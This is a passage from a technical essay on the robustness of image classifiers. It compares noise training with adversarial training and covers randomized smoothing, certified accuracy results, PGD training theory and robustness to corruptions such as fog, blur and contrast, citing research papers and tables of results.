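The adversarially trained network is worse on all three kinds of noise and better only when the perturbation moves pixels around. This is probably because it has learned to threshold its input, treating every pixel as either black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to one of these extremes. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across it, so thresholding removes the whole attack. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit and pushes about 5% of pixels across the threshold, leaving a digit with about 37 pixels completely reversed.

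Thresholding makes the network's response change abruptly, so the boundary is not even roughly flat at this scale and the linear relation no longer applies. The isoperimetric inequality still holds, but it concerns noisy images and Euclidean distance, while this network's gain is on clean images with a limit on the change to each pixel. Thresholding doesn't suit photographs, because their colour values are spread over the whole range and it would destroy much of the picture.

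### Curvature and the number of dimensions

How flat does a boundary have to be? Before the work of Ford and his co-authors, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had derived a condition. They compared the shortest perturbation that changes a network's label, of length r, with the shortest one inside a random subspace of m dimensions, which contains all combinations of m randomly chosen directions. With m = 1, the perturbation can only go back and forth along one random line. With m = n, it can go anywhere, as in an ordinary attack. For a flat boundary,

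shortest perturbation in the subspace ≈ √(n/m) × r

The reason is that a random m-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a share m/n of the squared length of w. Moving inside the subspace therefore approaches the boundary only √(m/n) times as fast as moving along w. For a single random direction, the approach is slower by a factor of about 55 on CIFAR-10 and about 400 on ImageNet, though this factor varies a lot between directions. Once m reaches a few hundred, the factor is nearly the same for every random subspace of dimension m.

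Random noise and attacks can be placed on one scale. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest that works without that restriction, and it may still be invisible. They also restricted an attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The words were imperceptible in the resulting picture, but the network mislabelled it "pineapple".

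To extend the rule to curved boundaries, they measure curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. Do this for both sides and for every point, and find the smallest radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by that radius, so it is 0 for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. The √(n/m) rule then holds, up to constant factors and with high probability, if

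κ × r ≤ 0.2 × m / (ζ × n)

for the boundaries with all nearby classes. Here ζ is a number of at least 1 that depends on m and on the probability we want.

For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, this requires the smallest ball to have a radius of at least 15,360 times r. If r is 0.23, the radius must be more than 3,500, while the cube containing all CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of only 55. The condition therefore requires the boundary to be almost perfectly flat. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may also hold for boundaries that bend more.

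The rule held very well when Fawzi and colleagues tested it on four networks with designs from 2014 or earlier, using 1,000 images for each network and subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. At that smallest size the rule predicts a factor of 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0. One of the four was an ordinary MNIST network, so the exception described above comes from how the other network was trained and not just from the digits.

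The evidence on curvature is more limited. The researchers could not measure κ in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where they met, and the theorem allows curvature there. An estimate from one set of cross-sections met the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the full dimension, which for ImageNet means more than a hundred directions rather than one.

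### Randomized smoothing

So far the argument has gone from errors in noise to adversarial examples. It also works in reverse, because a low error rate in noise can guarantee adversarial robustness if we change how the classifier gives its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a network with a vote. The network classifies many noisy copies of a picture, and the answer is the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then the vote can't change for any picture within Euclidean distance

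R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, R is again 0.23.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the picture by δ. All the noisy copies move with it, so their distribution has the same shape and a new centre. We know only that the network was right on a share p of the old distribution, so we have to assume the worst possible arrangement of its errors. For the attacker, the best places for errors are those where the new distribution is densest relative to the old one, and these form a half-space perpendicular to δ. In that arrangement, the share of correct labels after the move is

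Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − length of δ / σ)

In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.1 and to 63% after a move of 0.2. It reaches one half at 0.23, and the vote cannot change before then. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network. If the network is linear with two classes, the vote always matches the network's own prediction, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

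The same 0.23 therefore has three different meanings for an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1:

| Result | Needs a flat boundary? | What the 0.23 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relation | Yes | Exact distance from the clean image to the nearest error |
| Isoperimetric inequality | No | Upper limit on the median distance from noisy images to an error |
| Randomized smoothing | No | Lower limit on the distance from the clean image to a change in the vote |

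The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network on its own. If 99.9% of the panda's noisy copies at σ = 0.08 get the right label, the vote is correct for every picture within a distance of 0.247. The altered picture is well within that distance, at 0.024. The network alone labels it "indri", but a vote over noisy copies of it would still be right, because the region of errors is too small to contain many of the copies. So a network that is accurate under noise can still make errors on nearby pictures, but those errors don't change the vote.

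The proof assumes nothing about the network, so smoothing works with any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic. But the radius is only useful if the network is accurate in heavy noise, and ordinary networks aren't, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with noise.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampled noise makes the bound too high, and an attacker can't increase it by searching harder. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. An attacker can also change a picture so that the top two labels nearly tie, and a vote with few copies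 then gives no answer. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on their hardware.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within that radius changes the label. Apart from a small risk of sampling error, it is a lower bound on adversarial robustness, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0.

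Later methods remove the noise before the network classifies the picture. The strongest use a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. Carlini and colleagues introduced this variant, and Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured its certified accuracy with 10,000 noisy copies per image:

| Images | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
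|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, which is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. A larger σ raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise, so no single noise level is best at every radius. Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. With a classifier adapted to this system, they certified 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. This system outperformed an earlier variable-noise method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but the fixed level of σ = 0.5 in the table does better than both at those radii. Unlike that fixed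 level, the variable system can certify some images at 2.0.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier instead. A diffusion model misjudges some of the noise, so its cleaned pictures differ from real ones. They used a search like PGD to find the noise for which this difference harms the classifier most, and trained the classifier on the results. They claim the highest certified accuracy at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Diffusion still appears to be hard to beat on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that outperforms the older approaches in its comparison except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than those.

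*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher figures, 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0, but they are not comparable because it measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all values. By that measure, a ball of radius 0.5 is much smaller than the Euclidean ball of the same radius. The method also calculates the effect of noise by treating the network as linear near each picture, an assumption that the theorem of Cohen and his co-authors does not need.

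The best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 in the table above is 57.0% at radius 0.5, far below the 84.97% that the leading adversarially trained network achieves under attack at the same radius. Part of the gap arises because a certificate has to allow for the worst error set consistent with the votes, and a real network's errors usually help the attacker less than that.

One can also certify a network itself, without noise or a vote. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If a two-class network is K-Lipschitz and the sign of its score s decides the label, then no perturbation shorter than |s|/K can change the label. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe how designers build this limit into each layer, so that one pass through the network gives both the label and a guarantee that holds with certainty.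 Such networks have been hard to make large and accurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier networks of this type.

Smoothing rests on the same principle. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that, for any network, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ times the distance the picture moves. It therefore can't fall to 0, where p is one half, until the picture has moved at least σ times the original value of Φ⁻¹(p). Averaging over noise limits the vote's sensitivity, even though the network itself may have no such limit.

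## Is the remaining difference only one of optimisation method?

The difference goes beyond optimisation method, although the two training methods use nearly the same code. Noise training minimises the average loss over perturbations, while adversarial training minimises the maximum loss. Random samples give a good estimate of an average in any number of dimensions, but they can miss a maximum completely. The two goals can also require very different amounts of training data, and an attacker, unlike noise, can respond to a defence.

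### The two training loops

Let θ stand for the network's weights, L for the loss and η for the size of a training step. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, taken either over the weights (∇θ) or over the perturbation (∇δ). For one image x with label y, the loops are:

| Stage | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Draw δ from a Gaussian distribution | Draw δ at random from the norm ball |
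| Search | None | Repeat K times: δ ← Π(δ + α × sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y))) |
| Change the weights | θ ← θ − η × ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y) | θ ← θ − η × ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y) |

The search is PGD for the ℓ∞ ball. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so every value moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then keeps the perturbation inside the ball by limiting each change to at most ε in either direction. For a Euclidean ball, Π instead shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

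Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with seven search steps of size 2 and a maximum change (epsilon) of 8, on the 0–255 colour scale. If a colour value has already changed by 7, another step in the same direction increases the change to 9, and the projection reduces it to 8. Each search step needs its own gradient and the weight update needs one more, so this method computes eight gradients per update where noise training computes one.

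With K = 0, adversarial training is just noise training with the noise spread evenly over the ball. This is the best argument for treating the two as one method with an adjustable amount of search. But a little search doesn't give a little robustness. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network on an attack that takes a single step of size epsilon, and compared three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design:

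| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the one-step attack | Under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On seven steps of PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on the one-step attack is more accurate under that attack than on clean images, yet a longer search makes it misclassify every image. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and the network overfits to them. At smaller radii the loss is often close to linear, so the one-step attack produces nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is reasonable to train on.

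### Why training uses the gradient at the worst perturbation

In noise training, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for individual perturbations. The gradient from one random perturbation is therefore correct on average, and the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

Danskin's theorem justifies this for a maximum. Let δ* be the perturbation with the largest loss. When the weights change slightly, the loss at δ* changes, and the worst perturbation may also move to a nearby point. But δ* already maximised the loss over the ball, so that small move has almost no effect on the loss. The largest loss therefore has the same gradient with respect to the weights as the loss at a fixed δ*.

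The theorem requires a gradient that varies continuously, and this simple version also requires a single worst perturbation. Neural networks don't quite satisfy either condition. Many have sharp bends in their loss, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never land exactly on one. They also claim that if several perturbations are equally bad, the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the largest loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this claim with a counterexample.

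Following the gradient for one worst perturbation can make a network less robust if another perturbation is equally bad. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both currently 0, and two perturbations have losses 1 + u and 1 − 2u + v. Both losses are 1, so the perturbations are equally bad. If we follow the gradient of 1 + u and lower u to −0.1, that loss falls to 0.9 but the other rises to 1.2, so the network has become less robust. If we instead lower u by 0.1 and v by 0.3, both losses fall to 0.9.

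Latorre and colleagues therefore choose the training direction using several perturbations at once, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as finding the best combination of the perturbations' gradients. On CIFAR-10, this method made networks robust faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still does better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

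The search may also fail to find any of the worst perturbations. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one number x′ between −1 and 1. At the current weight, the loss is the square of x′ if x′ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the worst case is x′ = 1. If the search stops at a negative x′, the gradient with respect to the weight is zero, so training doesn't change the weight.

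In practice PGD seems to do much better than this. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had similar losses. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, though they can't rule out that isolated ones exist.

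Theory supports only a weaker claim. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD ends near a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but not necessarily the highest in the ball. The proof requires a small radius and a network whose width grows at least as fast as the number of input values to the power 5/2. For CIFAR-10, that means a width of about 500 million, ignoring an unspecified constant.

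### Estimating an average and finding a maximum

Suppose we test N independent random perturbations of an image and count how often the classifier is wrong. How far can this share be from the true error probability? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

probability that the estimate is wrong by more than t ≤ 2 × e^(−2Nt²)

N = 18,445 samples are enough for an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many colour values an image has, so it is the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

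Now suppose that none of the 18,445 sampled perturbations causes an error. We can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 6,000 perturbations would cause one. But an untested perturbation still could, so we don't know whether the largest zero-one loss is 0 or 1.

Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 for networks with ReLU units. A ReLU passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If we know which units are passing on their input, the network is a linear function and its worst case is easy to find. But 100 units can be on or off in more than 10^30 combinations. NP-hardness means that a method that was fast for every network could also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

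This result concerns the hardest networks. The worst case of a linear classifier has a simple formula, and the Lipschitz networks in the previous section come with guarantees that take little computation. Computing an average exactly can be just as hard, since it requires knowing whether the error probability is zero or merely tiny. Averages are easier because we can usually accept a small error in the estimate. Accepting a small error doesn't help with a maximum that is either 0 or 1, because any estimate guaranteed to be within 0.01 gives the exact answer.

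Running the network once on an altered picture is enough to confirm an error, but an attack that finds no error may not have searched for long enough. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, but only 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points.

A flat boundary shows how much a gradient can help the search. Suppose that it lies at distance epsilon/2 from a CIFAR-10 image, and that we add Gaussian noise with a typical length of epsilon. With 3,072 colour values, the standard deviation of the noise is epsilon/55.4. By the linear relation from the previous section,

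error probability = Φ(−(epsilon/2) ÷ (epsilon/55.4)) = Φ(−27.7) ≈ 10^−169

One gradient step of length epsilon always crosses this boundary, because the boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it. This works equally well in any number of dimensions. Random search will never find the boundary, although random noise of the same length would cross it 19% of the time if the input had only three colour values.

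Noise training can still move such a boundary if the noise is much stronger. Noise with a standard deviation of epsilon/2 crosses the boundary 16% of the time, often enough for training to correct the errors. This noise is typically about 28 times epsilon in length, and the picture must still be recognisable. For the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.25, which researchers use. But even stronger noise would rarely land in a narrow region of errors like the "indri" region near the panda.

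### Learning from a limited number of images

Even if a method could find the worst perturbation of every training image, the network would still have to be robust on images outside the training set. Learning theorists study this problem by fixing a class of classifiers and asking how many examples a learner needs to choose a good one from it. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. If it is finite, then with enough training examples from any distribution, the classifier with the fewest training errors will be nearly as accurate on new examples from that distribution as the best classifier in the class.

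Under adversarial attack, even a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 can be impossible to learn robustly with a proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of the class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs such a class. For any proper learner and any fixed number of training examples, there is a distribution on which some member of the class is perfectly robust, but the learner has at least a one in seven chance of choosing a classifier that an attacker can defeat on more than an eighth of cases.

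Their construction uses possible images that are far apart. Every classifier classifies all of them correctly but is wrong at a few isolated points, each close to one of the images, and no two classifiers share a wrong point. The learner needs a classifier whose wrong points are only near images that never occur, but it can't tell from a limited sample which images those are. Random noise from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on an isolated point, so every classifier here is perfectly robust to it.

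A majority vote among any three of these classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. The vote isn't a member of the class, so a learner that returns it is improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can achieve adversarial robustness for every class with a finite VC dimension, although the number of examples they need is sometimes exponential in that dimension. The impossibility result in the same work applies only to proper learners, though Robey and colleagues cite it as showing that adversarially robust learning can be impossible. Ordinary adversarial training is proper, because it returns a network of the same design it started with.

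Even when adversarial robustness is learnable, it can take more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and co-authors for two classes with spherical Gaussian distributions. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning doesn't grow with the dimension d, while adversarially robust learning needs at least on the order of √d/log d. For 3,072 dimensions, √d/log d is about 7, again leaving aside a constant, so the gap is not enormous.

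### Robustness to most perturbations

Both the extra examples and the loss of accuracy can disappear if a classifier only has to withstand most perturbations. Robey and colleagues proved this for the extra examples by constructing a class of classifiers for each share ρ₀ below one half. Learning a classifier from this class takes about as many examples as ordinary learning if it may fail on a share ρ₀ of perturbations, but the number grows in proportion to log₂(1/ρ₀) if it must withstand all of them except a set with probability zero. For a ρ₀ of one in a million, that is a factor of about 20. The proof uses the zero-one loss and a continuous distribution that covers the whole set of allowed perturbations, and it applies only to these specially constructed classes.

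Their result on accuracy uses the model of two Gaussian classes from the section on the shared formula. The best robust linear classifier is the one that would be best if both class centres were closer to the midpoint between them. For robustness to every perturbation of length up to epsilon, the centres move by the full epsilon. If the classifier may fail on a share ρ of the perturbations, they move by about

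epsilon × Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) ÷ √d

With a ρ of 1% and 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.042 × epsilon, so ignoring the worst 1% of perturbations makes the requirement about 24 times weaker. The result assumes that both classes have the same spherical spread, that the perturbations are uniform over a Euclidean ball, and that epsilon is less than each centre's distance from the midpoint.

Tolerating a few harmful perturbations doesn't always make learning easier. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that for every tolerated share ρ of perturbations below 1, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. In their construction, each classifier is wrong on exactly a share ρ of the perturbations around each image, the most the definition allows. A small extra region of errors near some of the images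 then makes the classifier exceed the limit there. Robey and colleagues had shown only that the tolerance helps for some classes, so the two results are consistent.

The sharp limit at ρ causes the difficulty. Raman and colleagues proved that if the loss rises gradually with the share of harmful perturbations, ordinary proper learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension. The plain average has this property, and so does a loss equal to the harmful share divided by ρ, capped at 1. But for the capped loss, their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ρ². At a ρ of 1%, it is about 10,000 times the bound for the plain average, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches zero.

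They also showed that the worst-case goal gives some protection in the average case. Suppose that a learner chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on its training images. With enough images, the share of new images on which that classifier fails against more than a share ρ of perturbations is at most slightly above the best worst-case error in the class. Robustness to most perturbations gives no such protection against attacks, as the CIFAR-10 networks of Robey and colleagues demonstrate. All the perturbations below lie in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255:

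| Training | Clean accuracy | Images on which at least 99% of random perturbations do no harm | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| For robustness to most perturbations | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

The middle network scores best on the goal it was trained for but has almost no robustness to attack, so poor optimisation can't explain the weakness. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ in their method produces networks that are more robust to attack but less accurate on clean images, so changing the goal shifts a network from one kind of robustness towards the other.

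### Repeated and adaptive attacks

An attacker can also try more than once. Suppose that 0.3% of random perturbations of an image cause an error, and that the attacker can see whether each attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in N tries = 1 − 0.997^N

This is 3% after ten tries and 95% after about 1,000. A system that allows only a few attempts is therefore much safer against random search than one that allows thousands. A camera that takes 1,000 noisy pictures will also produce about three errors at this rate. That may be acceptable in ordinary use, but an attacker may need only one error.

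An attacker can also design the perturbation for the particular network. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this matters by attacking their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations computed for different networks. All the perturbations came from seven steps of PGD at the same radius:

| Network used to compute the perturbations | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
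|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| Same design, ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Same design, separate adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 50.0% |

Perturbations computed for the ordinary network make it misclassify nearly every image, but they lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. If the altered images were saved, they would form a fixed test set like CIFAR-10-C, and a network could do well on it while remaining easy to attack. An attacker with access to the adversarially trained network would compute new perturbations for it and reduce its accuracy to 50%.

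The attacker can also change the search method. The network trained on the one-step attack looked extremely robust until Mądry and colleagues attacked it with more steps.

Adversarial training partly accounts for such responses because it computes new perturbations after every change to the weights. If it computed them only once, before training, the network would learn from a fixed corruption and could become vulnerable to other perturbations of the same size.

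## Does the connection extend from noise to blur, fog, contrast and compression?

The connection extends only partly beyond noise. Training on noise or on attacks usually also improves accuracy on blurred, pixelated and compressed pictures, but it lowers accuracy in fog and at low contrast. The geometric argument predicts neither result, because it relies on properties of Gaussian noise that most corruptions lack. Differences in spatial frequency explain the gains fairly well and the losses less well.

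### How far corruptions move an image

Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction and doesn't depend on the picture. Lowering the contrast is different on both counts, because it moves every colour value towards the picture's average. If m is the average and c is the share of contrast that remains, then

new picture = m + c × (x − m)

perturbation = −(1 − c) × (x − m)

Lowering a picture's contrast involves no randomness, so the error rate for one picture at one severity is either 0 or 1, and the linear relation gives no useful distance. If the network is wrong, we learn only that there is an error no further from the original than the low-contrast picture is. The same is true of JPEG compression and of any blur that has no random part. Fog is random, but its patterns are smooth, so they cover few of the directions in which a picture can change.

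Low-contrast pictures are also far from the originals. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured how far each corruption in CIFAR-10-C moves an image, using Euclidean distance and LPIPS. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares how two pictures activate the inner layers of a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

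| Corruption | Euclidean, mildest | Euclidean, most severe | Perceptual, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 | 0.359 |
| Shot noise | 1.67 | 5.13 | 0.341 |
| Impulse noise | 3.08 | 8.20 | 0.452 |
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 0.153 |
| Glass blur | 4.70 | 6.28 | 0.321 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 | 0.211 |
| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 5.40 | 0.189 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 | 0.227 |
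| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 | 0.266 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 0.332 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 0.132 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 0.386 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 | 0.198 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 | 0.202 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 | 0.153 |

On average, only the mildest defocus blur stays within the usual attack radius of 0.5 in Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to severity. Elastic distortion moves the image a shorter distance as it gets more severe, and brightening moves it further than fog does but causes fewer errors. Kireev and colleagues found that, as severity rises, perceptual distance follows a network's error rate more closely than Euclidean distance does, except for noise.

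Training inside a tiny ball often helps even with changes this large. Kireev and colleagues trained a network on attacks of Euclidean length 0.1, and it was more accurate than an ordinary network on twelve of the fifteen corruptions. The exceptions were fog, contrast and, by a small margin, brightness. Distance doesn't explain these exceptions. The most severe frost and fog move a picture almost equally far, yet average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 86.9% on frost and fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog.

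### Spatial frequencies

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, like stripes of different widths and directions. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture and carry large features such as a bright sky above dark ground. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern in a picture or a perturbation.

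Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect high frequencies, by removing or changing fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to rely on low frequencies and ignore high ones. Such a network would lose little when noise or blur destroys fine detail, but it would be less able to use that detail when fog hides the broad shapes.

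Ordinary networks can use fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on images that kept only their high frequencies, and it reached 50% accuracy.

To measure sensitivity, they scaled one wave pattern at a time to a fixed length and added it to test images with a random sign. The error rate for each pattern shows how vulnerable a network is to that frequency. On CIFAR-10, with patterns of length 4, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Noise training had a similar effect on ImageNet.

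A second experiment used random noise of length 8, restricted to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better when it contained only high frequencies.

These experiments show that the frequency preference exists, but not that it causes the changes in accuracy under corruption. For that, Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies before the picture reaches the network. This network never saw noise or attacks in training. The appendix by Yin and colleagues gives average accuracy over the five severities of each corruption in CIFAR-10-C:

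| Images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
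| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The filter alone reproduces the pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence that frequency is part of the cause. It does better than either training method on blur and pixelation but much worse on shot noise, so noise training must do more than teach a model to ignore high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and found that the successful perturbations were spread evenly across frequencies. On an adversarially trained network, they were mostly low-frequency. The frequency account therefore does not mean that attacks are high-frequency noise. Filtering out fine detail is a weak defence because an attacker can search for errors among the frequencies that remain.

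### The losses in fog and at low contrast

The clearest failure is on the most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 85.7% of these images correctly, compared with 55.3% for their adversarially trained network and 19.4% for their noise-trained one. Guessing would give 10%. In the most severe fog, the three networks scored 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0% respectively.

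Part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training in fog and at low contrast is a general loss, since the adversarially trained network is also about nine points less accurate on clean images. The measured loss also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The one that Ford and colleagues used averaged 92.2% over all contrast levels, ten points more than the one in the table above, although both had the same design. Compared with the network in the table, the adversarially trained network loses only five points on contrast, less than it loses on clean images. It loses about 17 points in fog, which its lower clean accuracy can't fully explain.

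Kireev and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the training radius. At radius 0.1, clean accuracy was 93.6%, only 1.5 points below the ordinary network's.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
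| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy in fog and at low contrast falls with each increase in radius, starting at 0.01. At radius 0.1, accuracy is 11.0 points lower in fog and 12.9 points lower at low contrast than it is for the ordinary network. A smaller radius reduces these losses but doesn't remove them.

The low frequencies of fog do not seem to be the whole problem, because training on random noise with the same frequencies did not help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network was more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but it was worse in fog at every severity. Its accuracy was 90.9% in the mildest fog, against 96.1% for an ordinary network, and 46.3% in the most severe, against 74.3%.

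The frequency account therefore fails its most direct test at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because they carry little of a photograph's content, but can't ignore low frequencies without losing most of the picture. Matching the average strength at each frequency also does not capture how the wave patterns line up, so fog and random noise can have identical strengths at every frequency and still look quite different.

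Brightness also shows that frequency alone doesn't determine how harmful a perturbation is. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the lowest frequency, which should hurt a network that depends on low frequencies. But the adversarially trained network in the appendix scored 87.1% on brightened images, almost the same as on clean ones.

Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this sensitivity from the gradient of a network with respect to its input, and found that it depends on the dataset and the network's design as well as the training method. A result for one CIFAR-10 network may therefore not hold for a different design trained on larger photographs.

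### Compression of noisy images

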